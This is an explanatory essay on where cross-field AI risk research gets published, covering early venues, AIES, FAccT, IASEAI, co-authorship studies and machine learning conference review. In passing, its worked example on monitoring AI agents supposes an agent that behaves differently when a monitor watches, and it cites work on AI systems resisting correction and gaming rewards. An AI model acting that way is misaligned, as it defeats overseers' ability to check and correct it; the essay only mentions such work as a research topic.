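# Where to publish AI risk research that spans several academic fields

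## What a publication venue does, and where early AI risk papers appeared

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Some of it is technical, such as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some of it is AI governance, the study of the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Many papers need both, or add philosophy or economics. In these cross-field papers, the argument relies on the methods of at least two disciplines, so referees from any one discipline can't check all of it.

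A venue is any outlet through which a paper becomes public, such as a journal, a conference, an internet forum or an organisation's own website. Workshops are also venues. They are small meetings attached to conferences, with lighter review and usually no permanent publication. Physicists and historians learn early in their careers which venues matter, but people who write on AI risk often have no established list to learn. One common explanation, which is harder to establish than it looks, is that no discipline's journals would take the work.

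### Four services that usually come together

Publishing in an ordinary journal gives an author four things at once: a dated record, a check on quality, readers, and credit. People who study publishing divide these functions slightly differently, but the differences don't matter much here. Lorig (2026), a mathematician who argues for abolishing journals in *Publishing Without Journals*, lists dissemination, certification, the allocation of attention, and career credit. *Peer review and journal models* lists five functions, with archiving as a separate item.

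Publication creates a dated record that establishes who had an idea first and gives others a fixed text to cite. Some venues, including some conferences, are archival. The text they publish is the permanent, citable version, and the author may not publish it again elsewhere.

Publication venues check quality through peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before the venue accepts it. An editor can also reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Many papers are rejected this way, often because they fall outside the journal's scope.

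Journals used to bring papers readers by distributing printed volumes. Distribution now costs almost nothing, so the remaining role of a good journal is to give readers a reason to open a paper over the many others published that week.

A publication venue gives the author credit. Lorig points out that hiring committees, tenure cases and grant panels rely on the journal's name because they cannot read every candidate's work closely. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper on the boundaries of the field, argues that disciplinary borders also affect whom the public sees as an expert and who is included in political discussions, and that this effect grows as journals, funders and university departments make those borders more rigid.

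A venue can provide some of the four services without the others. The clearest example is arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post their preprints. A preprint is a paper that its author makes public before peer review, or without it. According to *Scientific Utopia* (2012), arXiv began in 1991 as a way for a small group of physicists to share papers. It gives authors a dated record of their work. Under arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, the date stamp is when the author completes the final submission step, and its page on the *Availability of submissions* rules out back-dating the identifier. arXiv also gets papers to readers quickly. Scientific American reported that papers typically appear within a day, while journal authors frequently wait half a year or more.

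arXiv does not seriously check a paper's quality. Its page for *Volunteer moderators* describes a typical day as ten papers in about ten minutes. A moderator who sees nothing wrong does nothing, and the paper goes up. One exception is that since October 2025, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced, the computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment, only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) describes scientists who know that nobody has certified a preprint and who must decide for themselves whether it is sound enough to cite. It also observes that many authors send the same preprint to a journal at the same time, which suggests that they still want something arXiv can't give them.

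By contrast, two referees may have carefully reviewed a paper in an obscure journal, and its author can list it on a CV, but almost nobody will read it.

### How an editor picks referees

At a typical journal, a handling editor reads the abstract and perhaps the introduction, then either desk-rejects the paper or looks for referees. The editor finds candidates in the paper's reference list, on the editorial board, among people who have refereed for the journal before, and, at many journals, among names the author suggests. The editor writes to several of them. Some decline, some never answer, and the two or three who agree review the paper.

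Lorig calls a panel of that size, picked under time pressure and reading in private, a statistically weak instrument, and the experiments he collects support this. In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci took twelve articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors' affiliations with invented low-status ones, and resubmitted the articles to the same journals. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine of the articles went through review again, and referees rejected eight, mostly for serious methodological flaws. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had two independent committees review some of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the process. At the WSDM conference in 2017, reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured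 famous people and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who could not, so an author at a small institute unknown to the referees may be at a disadvantage.

All of that concerns papers within one field, where each of the two or three referees can at least judge the whole paper, so an editor can compare their reports and discount an odd one. When a paper spans two disciplines, the referees' expertise no longer overlaps, and each half has only one competent reader, or none.

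### One paper, two referees

"When is it negligent not to monitor an AI agent?" is an invented paper that is half legal and half technical. The legal half starts from the Hand formula, a test that some American judges use in negligence cases. Under this test, a defendant was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). The technical half measures one such precaution, a monitor, which is a second AI model that reads what an agent does and stops dangerous actions. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions in a public set of test cases.

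The paper then combines its two halves in an example. If an unmonitored agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million a year. The monitor removes 90% of that, or $4.5 million, and costs $2 million to run, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.

The machine learning referee finds a competent experiment with an off-the-shelf monitor, a familiar test set and no new method, and doesn't know whether a court would apply the Hand formula to software. The law referee finds a formula that law students learn in their first year, applied sensibly to a new technology, and has to take the 90% figure on trust. Both referees report, in effect, that the half they understand is not original and that they can't assess the other half. Both reports are reasonable, and so is the editor's usual decision to reject the paper.

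Neither referee has looked hard at the step that puts the 90% catch rate into the formula, which is the paper's only original part and also its weakest. The 90% comes from test cases written in advance, but the formula needs the catch rate in real use, perhaps with an agent that behaves differently when a monitor is watching. If the real rate is 30%, the monitor prevents $1.5 million of expected loss at a cost of $2 million, and the company was right to do without it. The monitor is worth buying only if the real rate is above 40%. A referee who knew both fields would check the catch rate first and might well reject the paper over it, but for a good reason.

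So two single-field referees can reject a good cross-field paper because each half looks ordinary, or accept a bad one because each half looks fine. The example doesn't show how often either happens. An editor can make both mistakes less likely by finding a referee who knows both fields, if one exists and has the time. Conferences such as AIES, which recruits reviewers from several disciplines, try to do this routinely, but AIES first met only in 2018. Before then, people who wrote on AI risk had to publish in venues that other communities had built, or start their own.

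### Where the papers went, 2001 to 2016

On 12 May 2001 the philosopher Nick Bostrom told the Extropians mailing list, a group of enthusiasts for radical future technology, that he had a presentable version of a paper on human extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2001) counted machine intelligence among the technologies that bring unprecedented opportunities and risks. He had already presented the paper at one futurist meeting and was about to present it at another, in Berlin. The journal version, Bostrom (2002), appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Oxford University's repository lists the article as peer reviewed and dates it March 2002, ten months after the email. It lists the publisher as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom helped to found a couple of years later. The paper therefore passed a quality check, but among people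 who already took the subject seriously.

Steve Omohundro's best-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, has a similar history. Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless-looking goals will still tend towards harmful behaviour unless their designers take great care. The paper's page on his website is dated 30 November 2007. The ten-page formal version appeared in the proceedings of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, according to the bibliographic record for Omohundro. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. In 2008 most AI researchers worked on narrower things, and the AGI conference was a venue for those who did not.

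David Chalmers was already one of the most prominent living philosophers of mind when the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit invited him to speak. The talk led him to work on the idea that machines able to design better machines might set off runaway growth in intelligence. His paper *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) ran to 59 pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It is also the best early account of how academics regarded the subject. Chalmers wrote that one would expect the idea to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers greatly, but that in practice it had not. The discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books, and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI). Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" might explain the resistance.

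The "perhaps" matters because Chalmers was reporting a lack of interest and guessing at its cause, and he mentioned no paper that an editor had refused. There was also little sign of resistance at the journal afterwards. Its editors solicited commentaries and devoted two issues to them, and Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, replied to 26 contributions. One famous author's paper had led the journal to publish two dozen other authors, including the economist Robin Hanson and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had published much of their earlier work on the subject on their own websites.

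*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) appeared the same year in *Minds and Machines*, a journal about philosophy and AI that seems a natural fit for its subject. The paper defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and a second thesis about the intermediate goals that very different agents would share. A philosopher can check nearly all of it without help from another field, so it is a poor test of how cross-field papers fare.

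The fullest record of a selection process comes from a meeting in Oxford in December 2012 on the impacts and risks of AGI. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group there, held it alongside that year's AGI conference, and Müller later called it the first conference on risks of AI. In the call for papers, the organisers asked how to combine computer science, mathematics and philosophy, and how to ensure rigour in a field without experiments. Müller (2014) reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that they accepted 11 of the 39 papers submitted (28%) after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Two keynote talks brought the number of candidates for print to 13. Nine arrived in time and passed a further reading by the editor, and these make up the special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial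 Intelligence* that Müller edited in 2014.

Judging by these figures, academic venues did not simply shut out early work on AI risk. An established AI journal devoted an issue to the subject. The 28 papers that failed had been submitted to a meeting whose organisers set it up because they wanted such work, so hostile outsiders don't explain the failures. Müller wrote that the bar had to be high because so little was known about the systems in question that the effort was in danger of looking "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He also thought that the word "singularity" had lost its standing in academic circles, and noted that only one submission had used it in a title.

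*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, had the strangest placement. It was first issued as a MIRI technical report (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013), after a kind of open review. The LessWrong post announcing it includes thanks to a great many of the forum's readers for comments on drafts. The survey was then published in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, though none of its 33 pages are about physics (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). The label "Invited Comment" at the top explains this, because an invited paper skips the step at which a journal would normally reject a paper so far out of scope without review.

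Despite the invitation, publication took eight months. The journal received the manuscript on 15 April 2014, accepted it on 13 November and published it on 19 December. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the meantime, and in a footnote to the survey the authors regret that the publication schedule left no time to take proper account of it. The survey had been available to read since 2013, so the physics journal added only certification and a citable publication for the authors.

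By 2016 some authors could do without that addition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems, including how to stop a system from gaming its own reward and how to let it explore safely. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they released the paper on arXiv in June. They were machine learning researchers writing for others in their field, rather than the outsiders that AI risk authors are usually thought to be. Given their affiliations, at least one conventional venue would very likely have considered the paper if they had wanted to publish it that way.

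### What the community thought was open to it

In January 2018 Kaj Sotala, the survey's first author, compiled a wiki page for people looking for somewhere to publish. *AI Safety Venues* (Sotala, 2018) lists journals and conferences that had already published on AI safety, AI risk or alignment and might do so again, with example papers for each. The page went through half a dozen revisions, all but one on 13 January.

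LessWrong's *AI Safety Venues* lists about two dozen example papers in at least ten groups. Several groups match placements described above. Bostrom's *Minds and Machines* paper is listed with one on confining an AI that only answers questions and another comparing AI doomsayers to sceptical theists. The *Physica Scripta* survey is listed with another paper by Sotala, on how feasible a rapid development of superintelligence would be. The page also includes a special issue on superintelligence from the journal *Informatica*, with a note that two journals share that name and authors should check they have the right one.

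The list can make journals look more open to AI risk papers than they were, because it records only acceptances. A journal that had accepted one such paper and refused twenty would look the same as a journal that had accepted the only one it received. The list can also understate how open journals were, because Sotala restricted it to AGI and excluded papers on the safety of narrower systems, which would have included most of the technical work close to ordinary machine learning. According to a note on LessWrong, nobody has updated the page since 2018, and a planned section on neighbouring topics such as forecasting and existential risk is still marked "(todo)".

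Even so, the list shows that in 2018 someone at the centre of this community could name around ten venues that had published the work. Most were specialist or interdisciplinary journals, and none of the examples comes from the main track of a large machine learning conference.

### Turned away, or never sent?

The record above contradicts the claim that no field's journals accepted AI risk research. But journals may have accepted it only through special routes, such as an invitation, a special issue or a conference that the field had set up for itself. An unknown author who submitted a cross-field paper to a leading journal in the ordinary way might still have been rejected. The placements fit this narrower claim reasonably well, since they include solicited commentaries, an invited comment in a physics journal and a special issue that grew out of the field's own meeting.

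They also fit the rival explanation that much of this work was never submitted to an editor. The survey in *Physica Scripta* gives some idea of how much of the early literature appeared outside journals. A correction to it reprints 33 entries from the reference list, covering Goertzel, Hanson, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Twenty of the 33 cite personal websites, blogs, wikis, forum posts or MIRI's own site. Seven of Yudkowsky's eight entries do, and the other is a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Four authors are a small and unrepresentative sample, and these four published online unusually often.

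A paper's web address doesn't show whether its author tried a journal first, but there are reasons to suspect that many did not. Authors could get most of a journal's services without one. The mailing list and the forum supplied readers within hours, and a dated post established priority. A journal could still add certification and academic credit, but that credit matters most to people who need an academic job. Staff at an independent institute with its own donors needed it less than a lecturer coming up for tenure. This is an inference from incentives, and it would seem just as plausible if journals had rejected every one of those authors.

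The two explanations also overlap. A researcher who has read Chalmers on academic resistance, or has heard from friends that journals won't publish on the subject, may decide not to spend eight months finding out. The paper then counts as never submitted, even though the reason is that its author expected a rejection. Separating the cases would require submission histories, editors' counts of papers received as well as published, or authors' accounts of where they submitted and what the referees wrote. Müller's count of 39 submissions and 11 acceptances is a rare figure of that kind for the years before 2018, but it comes from a meeting that was looking for such papers.

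## AIES and other conferences that cross fields

The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is an obvious place to submit a paper that combines machine learning and law, because its founders wanted papers like that. Since 2018 it has reported how many papers it received and accepted each year.

### How AIES began

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) founded AIES. *New Conference*, from the ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), set a submission deadline of 31 October 2017, with decisions due by 15 December. In the founding call, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, the organisers wrote that the subject needed experts from ethics, philosophy, economics, sociology, psychology, law, history and politics. Their dozen suggested topics included value alignment, human-level AI and controlling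 AI, which would also have suited the AGI meetings of the previous decade.

The first AIES conference had a programme chair for each of four areas. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, covered AI and jobs; Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, law; Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, philosophy; and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova, AI itself. The programme guide, AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists Müller, who had edited the 2014 special issue on AGI risk, among the reviewers. Two of the six sponsors, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, are non-profits that focus mainly on catastrophic risk. The other four were DeepMind's ethics group, IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University.

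The first AIES conference took place in New Orleans at the start of February 2018. It sold out, with over 300 people registered, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). It opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence, and at least three of the 32 papers in the main sessions were clearly AI risk research. Ryan Carey wrote on AI systems that resist correction, Matthijs Maas on regulating for AI accidents, and Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the dangers of talking about an AI race. By 2018, then, two mainstream computing societies were running a conference that accepted such papers through ordinary review. However, its chairs and sponsors were unusually sympathetic to this work, which may have influenced the early programme.

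### What a submission involves

The latest call, AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), set deadlines of 14 May for registering a title and abstract and 21 May for submitting the paper. Authors heard the decision on 16 July, eight weeks after the paper deadline, which is quick by journal standards. Accepted authors presented in Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October.

The paper can have at most ten two-column pages, including figures and tables. References have no page limit. One further page can hold optional statements on ethics, the authors' standpoint and the harm the work might do, but any discussion of the method's limitations has to fit into the ten. Reviewers need not read appendices. Chairs desk-reject papers that break the formatting rules, and nobody can join or leave the author list after the deadline. Authors may use a language model to edit their own text,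 but may not submit text a model generated unless the paper is analysing it.

When registering, authors choose one or more areas for their submission. The suggested topics range from labour relations to the environmental impact of AI, and a couple suit AI risk research, such as "control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" (scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check). Human-level AI was on the 2018 list but is no longer included. The organisers now especially encourage work grounded in real deployments and institutions, and work that connects ethical claims to specific legal or policy settings. A paper on how courts should treat a company whose AI agent causes damage fits that description well, but a paper on the likely goals of a future superintelligence would be harder to fit.

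Review is now double-blind, whereas in 2018 reviewers could see who had written a paper. The three programme chairs listed on AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026) page are a computer scientist (Aylin Caliskan), a philosopher (S. Matthew Liao) and a policy scholar (Daniel Schiff). AIES recruits reviewers widely, and for 2026 it invited people on an internet researchers' mailing list to nominate themselves. This gives the chairs a pool that includes lawyers, philosophers and engineers, which few journals have. The rules don't guarantee that a paper gets one of each, so the negligence paper could still get two referees who are each qualified to judge only part of it.

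AAAI normally publishes accepted papers as archival publications in its digital library. At least one author has to register, travel and present, which can be an obstacle for someone without an institution to pay for it.

Unusually, AIES has let accepted authors publish a one-page abstract in the proceedings (the published volume of a conference's papers) instead of the full paper since its founding call. The abstract must link to the full paper, and the link has to work for at least two years. Many journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings, so a philosopher or lawyer who published a full paper at AIES might be unable to publish it as the journal article that a hiring committee would look for. Referees treat papers submitted under this option the same as the others. The paper can also be under review at a journal at the same time, if the journal also allows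 it.

In 2018, authors could present a paper at AIES that a journal had already published, as long as only the abstract went into the proceedings. In 2026, AIES no longer takes papers that a journal or archival conference has accepted, so authors who also want journal publication have to go through AIES first. Preprints are allowed, but authors shouldn't cite their own because that would reveal who they are.

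### How many papers get in, and on what

*The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (AIES, 2025) lists the number of submissions and acceptances for every year of the conference so far. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus |
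|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% | – |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% | – |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% | 68 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% | 109 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% | 105 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% | 97 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% | 150 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% | 238 |

The two counts match for 2024 and 2025 but not for earlier years. They differ widely for 2022 and 2023, perhaps because the corpus included student abstracts from those years. By either count, AIES more than tripled in size between 2020 and 2025 while accepting roughly a third of submissions. The acceptance rate was lower in 2023 than in 2025, although the conference's co-chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive to date.

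AIES mostly publishes work on harms that AI causes now. The 2025 titles include dozens on bias and fairness, and many on healthcare, hiring, privacy and the EU's AI Act. Some papers are cross-field in the strict sense, such as "AI Agents and the Law", by Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a legal scholar.

Catastrophic risk is a small part of the programme. No title before the closing session contains the words "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence". On a generous count, someone working on AI risk would recognise about six of the 238 papers (2.5%) as part of the field. One measures whether AI agents drift away from the goals they were given, another sets out how to investigate incidents involving agents, and a third checks whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. The others are on the philosophy of interpretability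 (the study of what goes on inside a model), the widening use of the word "safe", and AI safety in emerging economies. Even if the closing session, on risk management, added another four, the share would be about 4%. Titles are a crude guide, though, and a paper on accountability may well discuss large-scale harm in its text.

One of the two keynote speakers, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, described the recent shift in the field's language "from ethics to safety, and from harm to risk" as worrying. Researchers who submit AI risk papers to AIES should expect some referees to agree with her.

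Silva and Oduro's corpus helps show whether AIES is unusual in this. They used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as mainly about safety, ethics, the reliability of ordinary systems or something else. Safety here has the fairly narrow sense of aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By that measure, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook the number of ethics papers (1,213). Nearly all the growth was at the big machine learning and language conferences. Over the six years, only 63 of 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the corpus, which are AIES, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and the much smaller EAAMO (on equity and access).

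Silva and Oduro conclude that safety research barely enters those three conferences. The number of safety papers is low, but the conferences are also small. They accepted 459 papers in 2025, and subtracting the figures for the other seven conferences from the totals leaves 27 on safety. That is 5.9%, almost the same as the 6.4% at the large conferences. Authors may be avoiding AIES and FAccT, but we can't tell from the count alone. Anyone presenting safety work at the three conferences does have an audience with other interests, since about 82% of the papers there that year were on ethics.

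Across all ten conferences, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about governance, policy or strategy, which is discouraging for cross-field authors. Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for another 28. The growth in safety papers at conferences has come from technical work on models, especially interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training.

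A model assigned these labels based on the papers' abstracts. Silva and Oduro checked a sample with a second model from another developer. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds because most papers passed that test. The overall trend should hold despite errors of this size, but a count of 27 papers could easily be off by several.

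Silva and Oduro collected all this to make an argument about race. Eight of the safety papers mention race, but none names Black communities. They argue that a field that leaves harms to these communities out of its idea of catastrophe can't claim to protect humanity. Their paper is part of a dispute between AI safety and AI ethics that affects all the cross-field conferences.

### FAccT and IASEAI

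FAccT, which the ACM runs, is larger and slightly more selective than AIES. Its 2025 programme chairs reported in a blog post, *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process*, that they received 812 papers and accepted 218 (26.8%). FAccT also lets authors publish only an abstract, but only 11 of those 218 did. Perhaps most authors there are content with a conference paper, or perhaps people who need journal articles don't submit.

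The post openly describes how hard it is to match papers with reviewers across disciplines. Authors and reviewers each picked from six focus areas, and reviewers could then request papers in the areas they had chosen. More than half of the papers were labelled "evaluations and evaluation practices", so the label was little help in choosing reviewers. For 150 papers, nearly a fifth of the total, the reviewers reached no clear consensus, and at least one programme chair read the reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion before deciding. The chairs that year came from computer science, philosophy and law. Authors had six days to answer their reviews, up from two in 2024. The extra time should help cross-field papers more than most, since their authors may have to explain to reviewers from one field what people in another take for granted.

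FAccT's stated scope is wide enough for AI risk. The chairs describe a "big tent" for research on responsible, safe, ethical and trustworthy computing, and they want future chairs to attract areas that FAccT represents less well. But in June 2023, when extinction from AI was in the news, FAccT scholars and practitioners signed a statement that emphasized existing harms, such as biased algorithms that deny people healthcare and language models that worsen misinformation. They asked policymakers to use the tools that years of research had already produced. The statement doesn't bind referees, but a paper that opens with human extinction will probably have a harder time at FAccT than one that opens with a system already in use.

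The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) deliberately put both "safe" and "ethical" in its name. Its second annual conference brought more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). AAAI Press publishes the proceedings, assigns each accepted paper a permanent identifier and has authors sign a copyright agreement, so publication there is fully archival. The online volume has 58 items, and the papers from the second conference came out on 15 July 2026. The conference's paper template has a setting for preprints, which authors may post freely as long as they don't say where they submitted the paper.

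The IASEAI volume, published by AAAI Press, mixes the two sides more than AIES does. It includes a paper by Google DeepMind researchers on testing whether advanced models can act stealthily, a study of AI companies' environmental promises, and a proposal by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The inclusion of that proposal suggests that IASEAI is open to AI risk research far from ordinary machine learning. However, the conference is new, and nobody can say yet how a hiring committee will regard it.

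### Who writes with whom

In that volume, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines whether safety researchers and ethics researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including AIES and FAccT, between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard matches that weren't really about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

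Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of all terms it matched, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

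Most of the links (83.1%) joined two people in the same camp. The figure would be about 50% if the two camps were equal in size and their members chose co-authors at random. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs within ethics.

Those percentages leave no room for links to mixed authors, yet 51% of the 4,564 regular authors in the same paper were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both camps. If safety has 100 internal links and these make up 73.5% of its total, about 36 links leave the camp. If the same 36 make up the remainder on the ethics side, ethics has about 77 internal links. Together that makes 177 internal links out of 213, which is exactly the reported 83.1%, and the other 36 all run between safety and ethics.

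The 83.1% figure can't come from dropping the mixed authors. Someone with only pure safety papers and someone with only pure ethics papers cannot have written one together, so without the mixed authors the figure would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. If so, the 83.1% describes links between people who lean the same way, and they overstate the split when they call these authors "exclusively focused" on one side.

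Another problem with the labels is that a joint paper links two authors and its keywords also count towards both authors' scores. If a fairness researcher joins a safety paper, her score moves towards safety, and the new link becomes more likely to count as one within a single camp. Some of the separation would therefore appear even if people ignored camps when choosing co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against chance with two null models, which are artificial networks that show what numbers to expect if there were no real divide. One model kept the network and assigned the camp labels at random. The other kept each author's number of links but redrew who was linked to whom. The 83.1% was well outside what either produced. Neither model addresses the problem of joint papers, because random labels also break the connection between a paper and its authors' camps.

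The null models matter more for the second result, about bridges between the camps. Roytburg and Miller write in the abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging connections, but "papers" looks like a slip, because their results table and its discussion are about authors. They measure bridging by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of such chains, and the top 1% lie on 58.0%.

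In nearly any network of researchers, a few people with very many co-authors connect everybody else, so this concentration doesn't show that the link between the two fields is especially fragile. With the safety and ethics labels assigned at random, the top 5% still lie on 86.4% of the chains, so the divide between the fields adds less than two percentage points. Roytburg and Miller's own table also contradicts their claim that connections collapse much faster than in the null models when the top authors are removed. After 200 authors are removed, the figure for the top 5% falls by 37 points in the real network, by 39 with random labels and by 59 in the redrawn network.

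The best evidence for a divide between safety and ethics researchers shows a moderate gap. Co-authorship chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers are labeled at random.

The gap may also differ from the one that matters for AI risk. Silva and Oduro matched most of Roytburg and Miller's papers to their own corpus and found that the two sets of labels agreed well on ethics. But only 27% of the 1,882 matched safety papers were about safety in Silva and Oduro's narrower sense. Another 31% were about the reliability of ordinary systems, and 32% were general machine learning papers that happened to use words like "safe". The safety camp in the network consists largely of people who study robustness, many of whom may never have considered catastrophic risk.

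This study can't show whether AIES and FAccT have brought the camps together. The two conferences supplied fewer than 1,500 of the original 102,329 papers, and Roytburg and Miller pooled all twelve conferences and all six years. A fair test would compare links formed at AIES with links formed at a conference like NeurIPS, or check whether people who had presented at the same AIES were more likely to write together afterwards. Roytburg and Miller think sharing a venue is not enough. They point out that even IASEAI's call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks, and they propose tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with mixed panels to review the papers.

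Co-authorship also captures only part of what a conference is for. Two people can read, cite, referee and argue with each other for years without writing a paper together, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network records none of this. The network also leaves out journals, workshops and preprints, where much AI risk research appears. Philosophers and lawyers often write alone, and a single-author paper creates no link. The two camps are also not disciplines. A paper by a lawyer and an engineer on liability for runaway AI agents would cross fields, but the network would record it as two safety researchers working together.

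## Machine learning conferences: main tracks, position papers and workshops

Most of the growth in published AI safety research has been at machine learning conferences. The three most important are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS. Their main tracks publish new research results. ICML has also had a track for position papers since 2024, and NeurIPS has had one since 2025. All three host workshops, which are easier to get into but earn an author much less credit.

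### Why the field publishes at conferences

In machine learning, a conference paper is normally the final, archival version of the work, whereas in philosophy or economics it is usually a draft of a later journal article. ICML, for example, publishes its papers in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*.

Machine learning has journals, but their authors come to the conferences for an audience. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) invites authors to present 88 papers from three journals at the conference for "increased visibility". NeurIPS's main track is far larger, and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.5%) in 2025, according to figures relayed by a forum user, root (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*.

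Conferences are also fast. Authors submitted papers to ICML 2026 by 28 January and had decisions on 30 April. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) gives 22 January as the deadline for the 2027 conference in Rio de Janeiro. The three conferences have deadlines at different times of year, so researchers whose paper is rejected rarely have to wait more than a few months to try again.

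### What main-track reviewers score

The typical main-track paper proposes a new method, tests it on a public set of tasks, and shows that it does better than the baselines, which are the existing methods for the same job. ICML's instructions for its 2026 reviewers are broader than that. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on four things:

- soundness (whether proofs, experiments or other evidence support the claims)
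- presentation
- significance
- originality

Under these instructions, a paper can count as original if it creatively combines existing ideas or offers an insight from evaluating other people's methods, even without introducing a new method.

ICML's overall recommendation, scored from 1 to 6, puts more weight on experiments. To earn a 5 ("accept"), a paper needs "good-to-excellent evaluation" and reproducible results. Limited evaluation is an example of a weakness that lowers a paper to a 4, and weak evaluation is among the reasons for a 2 ("reject"). An argument about what future AI systems might do has no evaluation in this sense. A sympathetic reviewer could still score it highly for soundness, but would have to read the scale generously to recommend acceptance.

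Governance papers also have a problem with significance, which ICML defines partly as advancing "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". The hypothetical negligence paper, which asks when a company is careless not to monitor its AI agent, mainly advances the understanding of negligence law. A reviewer who can't follow the legal half can give a low confidence score. ICML's scale runs from 1 to 5, where 1 is an "educated guess" about a paper outside the reviewer's area. The area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, may then have three low-confidence reviews and nobody to ask about the law.

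### A conceptual paper's route to ICLR

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann got a mostly conceptual paper on AI risk into ICLR, but it took them a while. It began as a forum post on 11 August 2022. The post, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), aimed to introduce alignment to people who already knew machine learning by translating older arguments about misaligned AI into the terms of deep learning. The preprint, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), followed on 30 August.

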